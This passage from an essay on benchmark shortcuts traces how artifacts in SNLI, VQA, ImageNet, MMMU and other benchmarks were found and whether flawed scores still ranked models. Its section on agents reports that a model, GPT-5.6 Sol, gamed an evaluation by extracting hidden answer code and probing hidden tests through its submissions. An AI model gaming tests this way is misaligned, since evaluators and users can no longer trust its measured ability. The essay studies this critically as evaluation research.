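| VQA | May 2015 | Same paper | Same paper: scores from the question alone | 0 | December 2016: paired photographs |
| MMMU | November 2023 | Same paper: text-only scores above chance | March 2024: questions answered without images | 4 months | September 2024: MMMU-Pro |
| HotpotQA | September 2018 | Same paper: some comparisons need only one paragraph | April 2019: one-step models | 7 months | No repair of the official test |
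| SQuAD | June 2016 | March 2017 | March 2017: a simple matching network | 9 months | June 2018: unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 |
| Story Cloze | April 2016 | February 2017 | February 2017: a classifier that saw only the endings | 10 months | 2018: revised endings |
| CNN/Daily Mail | June 2015 | Same paper: a word-distance rule did well | June 2016: a simple classifier and a reading of 100 questions | 12 months | No repair, but a move to human-written questions |
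| MMMU-Pro | September 2024 | Same paper: a warning that shortcuts may remain | 2026: leading models tested without images | 16 months or more | 2026: the B-Clean filter |
| SNLI | August 2015 | January 2016: writing strategies that matched labels | March 2018: a hypothesis-only classifier | 31 months | March 2018: the Hard test set |
| ImageNet | June 2009 | 2016: networks classified pictures with the object removed | 2019: BagNets | Over 9 years | 2018: the cue-conflict test |
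| Cue-conflict test | November 2018 | Same paper: a footnote on hard images | 2025: a critique of its design | About 7 years | 2025: a test that weakens one cue at a time |

The lags for the nine benchmarks range from zero to more than nine years, with a median of ten months. For SQuAD, the table counts the network that Weissenborn and colleagues built around a simple matching rule, although that network could have learned more than the rule. Counting only Jia and Liang's misleading sentences would raise SQuAD's lag to 13 months and the median to 12.

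ImageNet's nine-year lag was not all neglect, because neural networks did not do well on it until 2012, and Brendel and Bethge made their BagNets by modifying a network from 2015. Measured from 2015, the lag is about four years. It is also less clear than in the other cases that the rule is a shortcut, since many of the small patches that BagNets used showed parts of the object.

The median excludes the cue-conflict test because it was designed to measure a shortcut. The test still had faults, and researchers used it for about seven years before anyone published a detailed critique of its design. Hermann and colleagues had reported in 2019 that a network's shape bias could rise with almost no change in how often it named the shape, but shape bias remained the usual measure.

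For five of the nine benchmarks, the first sign of the gap was in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The makers had the relevant number, or had noticed the relevant kind of question, but usually treated it as minor. The lag is therefore often the time it took someone to follow up on a known oddity.

### From SICK in 2014 to SNLI in 2018

Of the language benchmarks, SNLI had the problem that went unnoticed longest, though several people came close to finding it before 2018. The earliest warning concerned SICK, the dataset that inspired SNLI. *Illinois-LH* (Lai and Hockenmaier, 2014) describes a system entered in a competition on SICK. One feature recorded only whether either sentence contained "not", "no" or "nobody". A model with that feature alone identified about 86% of the contradictions, while the complete system, which also compared the meanings of words and phrases, identified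 77%. The one-feature model never recognised an entailment, so its overall accuracy was 61.0%, against 84.2% for the complete system.

Lai and Hockenmaier explained that SICK had few contradictions and that most used explicit negation. When they removed common words from the sentences, they kept negation words because negation was informative "for this dataset and task". This was a sensible choice for competitors, who had no reason to ask whether a dataset with such a cue was a good test of inference. Their feature also used both sentences, so it gave no evidence that a model could do the task with only one.

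SNLI's makers knew about this cue and checked for it. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, wrote that adding a negation to the premise produced a kind of contradiction that was extremely easy to detect and had been somewhat common in SICK. His team labelled 100 random pairs from SNLI's test set by hand and found one such case. This suggests that few hypotheses were negated copies of their premises, though the true rate could still have been as high as about 5%. The check also covered only these near-copies, not negation words in general, which later turned out to be among the best clues to a contradiction.

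The same post listed other patterns that matched the labels. Eight of the nine pairs with an inserted phrase, adjective or adverb were neutral. All three hypotheses of the form "there is" or "there are" were entailments, and both unrelated pairs were contradictions. Bowman presented these as popular techniques among the writers, without asking how well they predicted the label. The post opens with a randomly chosen example, labelled a contradiction, whose hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". Two years later, Gururangan and colleagues listed "sleeping" among the words that indicate a contradiction.

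Reading 100 pairs was unlikely to reveal this. The sample had about 30 contradictions, and even the strongest clue words are so rare that each would appear about once or not at all.

Three Stanford students ran the right experiment a few months later. In *Multimodal Natural Language Inference*, Sitzmann, Marek and Keselman asked whether the photograph behind a caption would help a model judge the hypothesis. They trained classifiers on different combinations of inputs to measure what each input contributed.

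| Input | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 62.1% | 64.6% |
| Hypothesis and photograph | 59.7% | 67.1% |
| Hypothesis and premise | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| All three | 70.8% | 74.0% |

The researchers had expected a model given only the hypothesis to score about 33%. A model given only the premise did score 33%, because every premise occurs with all three labels. Adding the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy by only 9 or 10 points. These models were weak, and a better one would have gained more from the premise, but the hypothesis-only scores were already close to those that became famous in 2018.

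The students also saw that negation could not fully explain the result, because their hypothesis-only models got at least 60% right on each of the three labels and did best on entailments. They suspected a difference in grammar or tone and asked how to design the writing task to prevent it. In their abstract, they called the result a weakness of SNLI, although it was a by-product of a project about images.

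This is almost certainly the course project that Poliak and colleagues credit in a footnote with independent discovery. The report is undated but cites a paper from May 2016. In his course slides *Natural Language Inference*, Potts dates Keselman's observation to a 2016 project for the Stanford course. Slides by Potts and MacCartney (2016), *Models for natural language inference*, show that the course ran that spring. The students therefore probably finished around June 2016, ten months after SNLI's release and 21 months before the first published demonstration.

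Christopher Potts was also one of SNLI's four authors, and the students mention asking the authors about a detail of their neural network. At least one of SNLI's makers was therefore close to the discovery in 2016, though it is unclear how soon he saw the result or how many others heard of it. The idea of judging a dataset with a crude model was not new. In 2009, Bill MacCartney, who taught the course with Potts, used a simple model that ignores word order to compare the difficulty of older inference tests.

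In April 2017, Rudinger, May and Van Durme searched the dataset for stereotypes that workers had added when writing hypotheses (*Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*). Using pointwise mutual information, they found that captions about women tended to prompt words such as "gossip" and "husbands", and captions about men words such as "supervisors" and "contractors". The gender stereotypes seemed especially strong in neutral hypotheses, and the researchers suggested that asking for a sentence that merely "might be true" encourages such stereotypes. They also noticed that workers often made a contradiction by replacing one nationality or ethnicity with another.

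By 2017 they had traced patterns in SNLI to its instructions, using the same statistic that Gururangan and colleagues used a year later. But because they were interested in stereotypes, they measured how words in the hypothesis were linked to words in the premise, not to the label. They also chose not to train a model, so that their findings would not depend on one. A model would have shown how well the clues together predicted the label.

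Three groups then published hypothesis-only results within about two months. Gururangan and colleagues were first, in March 2018, followed by Tsuchiya and by Poliak and colleagues. The timing looks less like coincidence given that several of these researchers had seen similar faults elsewhere and knew what to look for. The first group included Roy Schwartz, who had led the Story Cloze study a year earlier, Omer Levy, who had shown in 2015 that models of inference between single words relied on artifacts, and Samuel Bowman, SNLI's first author. Rudinger and Van Durme co-authored the Poliak paper, which describes the Story Cloze findings as part of its inspiration.

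### What set the pace

Testing SNLI took little work, so the effort required does not explain the delay. The students had little time, restricted their linear classifier to 10,000 word features and trained their network for only ten passes through the data. An even simpler test was possible from the start. The linear classifier that Bowman and colleagues published with SNLI already had separate features for the words and word pairs in the hypothesis, and training it on those alone would have produced a hypothesis-only baseline. HotpotQA needed more work, since Min and colleagues built a restricted model and classified 100 questions by hand, yet their paper came out nine months after the benchmark.

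The effort needed to test them explains more of the delay for the image benchmarks. Researchers had to design a network that could not detect whole shapes before they could show how well it did on ImageNet, and Burgert and colleagues had to develop and check ways of weakening shape and texture separately.

Incentives explain the SNLI case better. By March 2017, 26 papers had reported an accuracy on SNLI, and the best score was 88.8%. A team trying to raise that score benefited from the cues whether or not it knew about them. A hypothesis-only run would have taken time and, if it scored well, made the team's own result less impressive. The students ran it because their question required a control. Longjohn and colleagues describe the wider problem that machine learning researchers get little credit for work on data. A large cash prize for breaking benchmarks might change that, but a published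 score was the more obvious reward in 2016.

An unexpectedly high score can also lead researchers to check a benchmark for artifacts. Niven and Kao investigated the argument task because BERT did better than seemed plausible with so few training examples. Such checks come late, because a model must first become good at using the cue. Researchers may not check at all when they expect high scores, as they did for a dataset with half a million training pairs.

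SNLI and ImageNet were among the most widely used of the nine benchmarks in the table, yet they had the longest lags, even though more people handled their data. All nine are well known, so we can infer little from them about obscure benchmarks.

Reporting a partial-input score in the release paper can reveal the gap immediately, as it did for VQA. MMMU was also released with text-only scores from language models, and other researchers reported a serious problem within four months. Two cases are not much evidence, and publishing the score did not lead to a quick repair for VQA, whose balanced version appeared 19 months after the original. Still, the score gave later researchers a figure to explain, while SNLI's users could compare results only with a majority-class baseline of about a third.

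Documentation can also help readers find artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues could connect clue words such as "outdoors" with the example in SNLI's instructions because they could read those instructions. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 papers that introduced computer vision datasets, 36.6% of which did not describe the people who labelled the data. Without that description, readers are less able to guess what habits the work encouraged.

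### Gaps that nobody has found

The median of ten months comes from nine famous benchmarks whose shortcuts were exposed, so it is not an estimate of how long a typical shortcut survives. A benchmark with an undiscovered shortcut has no discovery date and cannot be included in the table, even if it has been in use for ten years.

The distortion is greatest for recent benchmarks. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of flawed benchmarks that researchers expose within *t* months. If all the benchmarks are *c* months old on the day of the count, the share of the exposed ones with a lag of at most *t* is

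*F*(*t*) / *F*(*c*)

MMMU's lag of four months, compared with 31 for SNLI, is weak evidence that exposure has become faster, because flaws that take longer to expose are still missing from the record for recent benchmarks. Suppose researchers expose half of all flawed benchmarks within 60 months of release, with the same chance of exposing each remaining one every month. Among benchmarks 35 months old, as MMMU is in October 2026, they would have exposed only a third, with a median lag of about 16 months. Counting only those cases would underestimate the true median by a factor of almost four.

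Medical researchers face a similar problem when they study survival while some patients are still alive, and they have standard methods for it. Using those methods here would require a list of all flawed benchmarks, including the ones not yet exposed. Nobody can make that list, because a benchmark with a hidden shortcut looks the same as one without a shortcut.

Shortcuts in famous datasets are also more likely to come to light, because researchers have more to gain from exposing them and reviewers are more likely to care. Outside researchers may never run partial-input tests on hundreds of smaller benchmarks. Any shortcuts in those benchmarks could go unnoticed for much longer, although some of the benchmarks may have none worth finding.

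Errors in well-known datasets can also go uncorrected for years. The German Credit dataset, a collection of bank records from 1994, is a common test for programs that predict whether a borrower is a good risk. Longjohn and colleagues describe how its documentation mixed up or misdescribed the categories of eight variables. For example, people who lived rent-free appeared under the code for tenants. Ulrike Groemping traced the papers on the data's origins and published a corrected version in 2019, 25 years after the original. This was a documentation error rather than a shortcut, but it was visible to everyone who used the data.

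### Wrong answers and faulty tests

Wrong or ambiguous items also go unnoticed for a time, and models are used differently to find them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. Three of the 15 are benchmarks in the table or their successors.

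| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Removed as ambiguous or badly written |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 250 | 66 |
| HotpotQA | 250 | 86 |
| VQA v2.0 | 600 | 352 |

These counts came more than six years after HotpotQA's release and about eight years after the balanced version of VQA. They don't mean that a third of HotpotQA is wrong, because Vendrow and colleagues wanted questions on which a perfect model would score 100% and so also removed those with too many acceptable answers to list. In 2019, Min and colleagues found only four wrong or ambiguous answers among 100 HotpotQA questions of one type. But the method used for the counts misses any bad question on which all the models agreed with the official answer.

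Vendrow and colleagues attribute the delay to how benchmarks are usually used. Scores level off at around 90% to 95%, researchers blame the remaining errors on bad labels, and they move to a harder test, so nobody has much reason to check whether the labels are to blame. For most of the 15 benchmarks they examined, bad items accounted for more than half of the models' failures, but on most of the cleaned versions no model was perfect.

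Better models make errors in a benchmark's official answers easier to find, because an item is worth checking when a strong model disagrees with its label. But they can make shortcuts harder to notice. A weak classifier's score of 67% without the premise clearly shows that something is wrong, whereas a strong model's score of 95% on complete items doesn't, on its own, show how the model chose its answers.

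Some of the bad questions came from SQuAD 2.0, which added unanswerable questions so that a model could no longer assume that the passage contained the answer. One of them is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Vendrow and colleagues traced it to an ordinary SQuAD question in which a worker had replaced "is" with "isn't". Negation was also a quick way to write contradictions in SNLI, but here it made the question nonsensical.

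SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems, and a program checks each proposed fix by running tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software developers had screened the problems by hand. In February 2026, 18 months later, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

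The auditors chose problems with many failures, where faulty tests were most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems with faulty tests are about 16% of all 500, though the 362 outside the audit could contain more. Faulty tests make scores too low, while training exposure makes them too high. Together they could do more harm, because a model that remembers the original fix may pass a test that rejects a different but correct one, and its high score would then partly reflect memory rather than programming ability.

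An 18-month lag is within the range for shortcuts, and here too the first careful screening missed the flaw. The developers who screened the problems could judge whether a test looked fair, but in 2024 they had far fewer model solutions to check that judgment against. The people who checked SNLI's labels also lacked the evidence they needed, because they always saw both sentences and so had little chance to notice that one alone could give away the label.

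### Whether makers now check first

Poliak and colleagues asked in 2018 that papers introducing inference datasets include a hypothesis-only baseline, and that models tested on SNLI and MultiNLI be accompanied by a version given only the hypothesis. Some parts of the field adopted such checks. Zellers and colleagues reported in 2019 how well BERT did on SWAG when given only the endings, and Yue and colleagues removed questions that language models could answer without the picture before releasing MMMU-Pro. The Stanford course where the students made their discovery later taught it as standard material. The slides by Potts list artifacts in visual question answering, story completion, reading comprehension, stance detection and fact verification.

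These examples come from people who already worried about shortcuts. The review by Bean and colleagues is broader and less encouraging. Just over half of the articles it covered offered evidence of construct validity. That figure includes many kinds of evidence, so the share of articles with a partial-input test may be much lower. It also combines articles from different years, so it cannot show whether newer benchmarks are better. Counting the release papers that report partial-input scores each year would answer that question and take fairly little work.

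Bean and colleagues also found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, as Ulurmak and Kurban note. Checks for shortcuts need these statistics too. On the 430 yes-or-no questions of VQA-RAD, a model that guesses will score between about 45% and 55% in 19 runs out of 20. A score of 54% without the scans would therefore be no evidence of a shortcut, though a model that scored 51% could still be using a small one.

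Exposing a dataset's flaws often has limited effect, because the original data stay in circulation. Longjohn and colleagues report that researchers have continued to use the uncorrected German Credit data widely. They recommend that dataset hosting sites review data before release, collect users' complaints in one place and give every corrected version a new number. SNLI's Hard test set has been available since March 2018, but Mathew's 2026 study of how to reduce SNLI's artifacts still uses accuracy on the ordinary test set as its main result.

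## Whether flawed benchmarks still tracked progress

When models use a shortcut, part of their score does not reflect the ability being tested, but the score may still rank them correctly. Whether it does depends partly on why scores and ability differ, which researchers explain in different ways. The benchmark may have been a poor measure from the start, or years of competition may have made it one. The ability may have been too general for any dataset to capture. Or some of the supposed shortcuts may be real regularities that people happen not to use.

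### Scores that reflect the wrong thing

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argues that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score, not to the test itself. He describes two ways that meaning can be wrong. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores also reflect something other than the concept being tested, or construct. Clues in the wording can make a test too easy, and difficult prose can make a history test too hard for people who know the history but read poorly. Construct underrepresentation means the test covers too little of the concept.

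Benchmarks have had both faults. Clue words made SNLI too easy. CNN's questions tested too little of reading, because nearly all the answerable ones needed only one sentence from the article. The program that confused people's names also made other questions impossible to answer, for reasons unrelated to reading.

Such faults can exist from the first day without spoiling comparisons between models. Let *a* be the part of a model's score that it earns through the intended capability, and *c* the part it gets only from cues. The difference between two models' scores is

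(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)

If cues raise both models' scores by the same amount, the second bracket is zero and the ranking is right, although both scores are too high. The ranking is wrong only when cues raise the less able model's score by enough extra to put it ahead.

The three models that Gururangan and colleagues tested ranked in the same order on the Easy and Hard parts of SNLI and MultiNLI. On SNLI, the best model led the worst by 1.8 points overall and by 3.3 on the Hard items. On MultiNLI, it led by 5.0 points overall and by 8.3 on the Hard items. This suggests that the higher scores did not come only from better use of cues in the hypothesis. But three models are a small sample, and the Easy scores had less room to rise.

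### What Goodhart's law requires

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that any statistical pattern people have noticed is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People often shorten this to the claim that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. In Goodhart's wording, a relationship holds at first and weakens after someone uses it for control. Showing that a popular benchmark fits this description therefore requires evidence that its score once followed the ability more closely, as well as evidence that the benchmark is flawed.

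Similarly, Ulurmak and Kurban treat the four forms of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished as possible explanations that each require evidence of their own mechanism.

| Form | How the score and the ability separate | A possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck | Reporting the best of many training runs |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones | Near the top of a benchmark, wrong labels cause much of the remaining error |
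| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that does not raise the ability | Training on the templates of HANS |
| Adversarial | A person or system exploits the measure | An agent that looks for the hidden tests |

SNLI is a poor example of the law because its cues were there before anyone competed on it. The same is true of VQA's guessable answers. ImageNet is a more natural place to look for it, since researchers had spent almost ten years trying to raise the same score.

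### ImageNet, tested again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test pictures. They returned to Flickr, the original source, for photographs from about the same years, and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions. They then tested old and new models on 10,000 of these pictures.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
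|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed. A straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

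A model that was 10 points better on the old test was about 11 points better on the new one. If later models had improved mainly by fitting the old pictures, their gains should have shrunk on the new test. On CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on a new one.

Luck in choosing the best model also can't explain such a large drop. If 1,000 models each had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors, the best score on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures would be only about 0.6 points too high. Recht and colleagues admit that overfitting could have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which would not show in the slope or change the models' ranking.

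They thought the new pictures were slightly harder. For each picture, they had calculated a selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who picked it as an example of its category. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original when they chose new pictures to match the original's selection frequencies, but 2.1 points higher when they chose the most frequently selected ones.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching had been biased. Each picture's selection frequency came from a small number of workers, so some pictures got high values by luck. The pool of new candidates was worse on average than the original test set, so a new picture with the same measured frequency as an old one was probably less clear. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, only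 about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the order could survive a change in difficulty. Give each network a skill *s*, and let the difficulty of the pictures follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ[(*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is zero and μ rises from 0 to 0.5, a network with a skill of 1.5 falls from 93% to 84%, and one with a skill of 1 falls from 84% to 69%. The better network stays ahead and loses less.

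Under this model, one number describes a network's skill. That may be reasonable for new pictures from the same source, but those pictures also contain the same cues. For example, anglers still hold up their fish, so a BagNet can still use the fingers as a cue. The replication is therefore good evidence against Goodhart's law as an explanation of ImageNet's faults, but much weaker evidence that ImageNet ranked models by their ability to recognise objects in unfamiliar settings.

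### When the order changes

Rankings are less stable when the new test changes the cues. In Hermann and colleagues' study, a standard ResNet-50 beat the version with the most heavily altered training by several points on ImageNet but lost to it on sketches. Different training runs of BERT scored almost the same on MultiNLI but very differently on some sentences in HANS. Removing guessable questions with B-Clean also reversed the order of two closely matched models on two benchmarks.

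Flawed scores could thus distinguish AlexNet from much later networks, but they were a poor way to choose among models with similar scores, which developers often have to do. The ResNet-50 example also shows that a lead of several points can be misleading when a developer wants a model for a different kind of picture.

SNLI had some value as training data, apart from how it ranked models. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) used its sentence pairs to train InferSent, an encoder that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They then trained new classifiers on top of the encoder for other tasks. InferSent consistently beat earlier encoders trained without labels. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018) describes it as the state of the art for transfer to tasks that depend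 on meaning, such as judging how similar two sentences are.

A model that had learned only a list of clue words would hardly have been so useful. However, this is evidence about SNLI as training data, and a dataset can train good encoders even if its test scores are misleading. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) also warns that SNLI's artifacts can strongly bias encoders like InferSent, which must learn almost everything about sentence structure from the data. To measure how much of the benefit came from learning inference, researchers could train the same encoder once on hypotheses with their premises and once on hypotheses alone, then compare the two versions on other tasks.

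The benefit also shrank as pretraining improved. In 2020, Vania and colleagues found that extra training on human-written inference pairs hardly changed RoBERTa's results on other language tasks, though they used small sets of pairs.

### Abilities too general for one dataset

Raji and colleagues think the problem starts with the claim that a dataset can measure something as broad as language understanding. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to show everything in the whole wide world, a claim that adding more rooms would not make true. The museum's rooms are an odd mixture, including one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

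GLUE's makers chose its tasks from about 30 proposals by colleagues, partly for practical reasons such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues count eight tasks, half of them forms of inference. ImageNet's categories came from an existing English dictionary database, and 45% of its pictures came from the United States, with about 1% each from China and India. Neither benchmark was based on a theory of language or vision. In Messick's terms, both underrepresent the abilities they are meant to measure, and removing every shortcut cue would not fix that.

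The argument is convincing about general claims but doesn't explain shortcuts. Detecting pneumonia in an X-ray is the kind of narrow, practical task Raji and colleagues recommend for benchmarks, but Zech and colleagues' network could still score well by recognising the hospital. A narrower claim is easier to check but still needs checking. For broader questions, Raji and colleagues suggest other methods, including error analysis and sets of test items that cover a problem systematically.

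*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes deriving a test's criteria from an explicit account of how the ability works. For inference, even a brief account would have required the answer to depend on the premise, and SNLI's makers could have tested for that dependence before release. The procedure only produces candidate criteria, so researchers would still need experiments to find out whether they work.

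Another response is to combine many imperfect benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that Kearns submitted in 2025, models each score as the result of a few underlying capabilities plus measurement error. In simplified form, model *i*'s score on benchmark *j* is

score*ᵢⱼ* = Σ*ₖ* (weight*ⱼₖ* × capability*ᵢₖ*) + error*ᵢⱼ*

Psychologists use similar models for intelligence and personality. When these are applied directly to language models, the result tends to be one dominant capability that mostly reflects the number of parameters. Methods based on scaling laws predict performance from size but leave out measurement error. In Kearns's model, size influences the capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. On results from a large public leaderboard, his model fitted better than the psychologists' version and predicted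 scores on unseen tasks better than the scaling-law version.

Kearns argues that many measurements should give a better estimate than one, by the law of large numbers. That works for errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. If *n* benchmarks have independent errors with variance σ², and they all share a cue that adds variance τ², the error variance of their average is

τ² + σ²/*n*

Adding more benchmarks reduces only the second term. If many multiple-choice tests let models eliminate the odd option out, the analysis could count skill at elimination as a capability. Combining benchmarks is therefore more useful when their makers wrote them in different ways.

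### Predictive features that people do not use

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In one case, a network labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such changes often affect features that really predict the label. Many researchers had taken the errors as a sign that networks had learned noise.

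For a label *y* of +1 or −1 and a feature *f*(*x*) with a mean of zero and a variance of one, they call the feature useful if

E[*y f*(*x*)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the most harmful permitted change δ to every picture:

E[min over δ of *y f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

Suppose a feature equals *y* on 90% of pictures and −*y* on the rest, so its usefulness is 0.8. If the worst permitted change shifts the feature by 0.3 in the wrong direction, its usefulness falls to 0.5. If the change can shift the feature by 2, its usefulness falls to −1.2, and on average the feature points to the wrong label.

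Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take a picture, such as one of a dog, and pick a class at random, such as cat.
2. Alter the picture almost invisibly until an ordinary network calls it a cat.
3. Label the altered picture "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. Train a fresh network on these pictures and test it on normal ones.

Nearly all the training labels look wrong to a person, but the new network still classified normal pictures well. It could not have learned what cats look like from the visible dogs, so it must have learned from the faint changes, and what it learned from them must also be present in normal pictures of cats.

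Other researchers dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that truly useful features should let a network learn good general representations, and questions whether these do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive features from those that exploit blind spots in one network's weights, two kinds that Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for.

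Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects the dispute to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald seen before that date is both green and grue, so the observations alone can't explain why people expect emeralds seen later to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner points out that there may be other useful similarities that networks detect and people don't. He also warns that some of these could be artifacts of the method, like lens flare in a photograph, which can help with prediction but give a scientist little information about the scene.

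The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues can't show whether a feature belongs to cats in general or only to one collection of cat pictures, because its test pictures came from the same source as its training pictures. By their definition, the metal token in a hospital's X-rays is also a useful feature. Results on pictures from other sources would be better evidence that a feature belongs to cats in general.

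Their argument is a good reason not to call every unfamiliar feature a shortcut. Messick likewise notes that what counts as irrelevant depends on the concept being measured, since skill at explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader mathematical ability. But the argument does little to defend SNLI, where "outdoors" predicts entailment because of how crowd workers completed a writing task. The word would be almost useless for judging inferences in ordinary text.

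### Agents that work on the score

In the older cases, a model learned its shortcut in training and then applied it to fixed test items. An agent can run programs and take many steps, so it can also look for ways to raise its score during the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as an application of item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes people *t* hours is

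P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Results on the longest tasks have a large effect on *h* when a model solves most of the shorter ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent program. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

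| How METR scored detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Scoring cheating as failure is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Scoring it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks. METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

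This cheating fits the adversarial form of Goodhart's law much better than SNLI does, because METR observed the mechanism. Unlike a constant bias, it also makes models difficult to compare, because two models with the same programming ability could get very different scores if one cheated more often.

An agent can also lose points for reasons unrelated to its ability. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined two public leaderboards using only their published records. One of them, HAL, included a customer-service test about airline bookings, on which language models were run with two different programs. On the tasks that used the booking database, the general-purpose program scored 13 points lower than the one built for the test.

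The gap between the two programs arose because the grading code ran only after certain endings, and the general program often ended conversations in other ways. The code graded only 51% of the general program's conversations and recorded the rest as failures, whereas it graded 98% of the specialised program's. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations by the same rule, the general program's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap disappeared.

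Most of that gain came from tasks that required only looking something up. The rule counts these as passed whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. Correcting the overly harsh rule therefore made the results depend more on this lenient one. On tasks that required changing the database, the general program's accuracy rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33.

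The correction reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings among HAL's runs, or about 14%. An announced update to the grading code of the other leaderboard, τ²-bench, reversed 4 of 136, or 3%, and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Most of the order stayed the same in both cases, but a buyer deciding between two neighbouring models could have chosen differently. Liu also found that HAL had doubled the reported cost of some runs and not others, which distorted its comparison of cost with accuracy. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings, but left the archived results unchanged.

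### What thermometers suggest

A faulty measure can also help people correct their idea of what they are measuring. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains, inquiry starts from an imperfect position, which people then use the results to correct.

Chang's main example is temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with what they felt. Thermometers then showed that touch could be wrong, as when the same water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one. But nobody could check a thermometer against the true temperature, because they had no better way to measure it. According to the Diversity Reading List's entry on his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, Chang asks how scientists tested thermometers without circular reasoning.

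Scientists had to learn how to make even the boiling of water stable enough to serve as a fixed point for thermometers. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to bring order to thermometry.

Natural language inference has followed part of this course. SNLI turned a rough idea of what a person would infer into three labels, and its failures led researchers to make the idea more exact by adding requirements that SNLI's original label checks did not test. They now test whether a model's answer changes when the premise changes, and whether the model can reject a false hypothesis made from the premise's words. Gardner and colleagues also tried to state what understanding requires, proposing that no single word should predict the label, although others dispute this rule.

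Thermometry also needed different instruments to agree, and tests of inference do not yet do so. For example, when Min, Yang and Wein gave GPT-4o sentence diagrams, its score rose on HANS but fell on MultiNLI. Researchers have corrected the first measure and learned more about what it missed, but they still lack a common scale for measuring how much a model's inference has improved.
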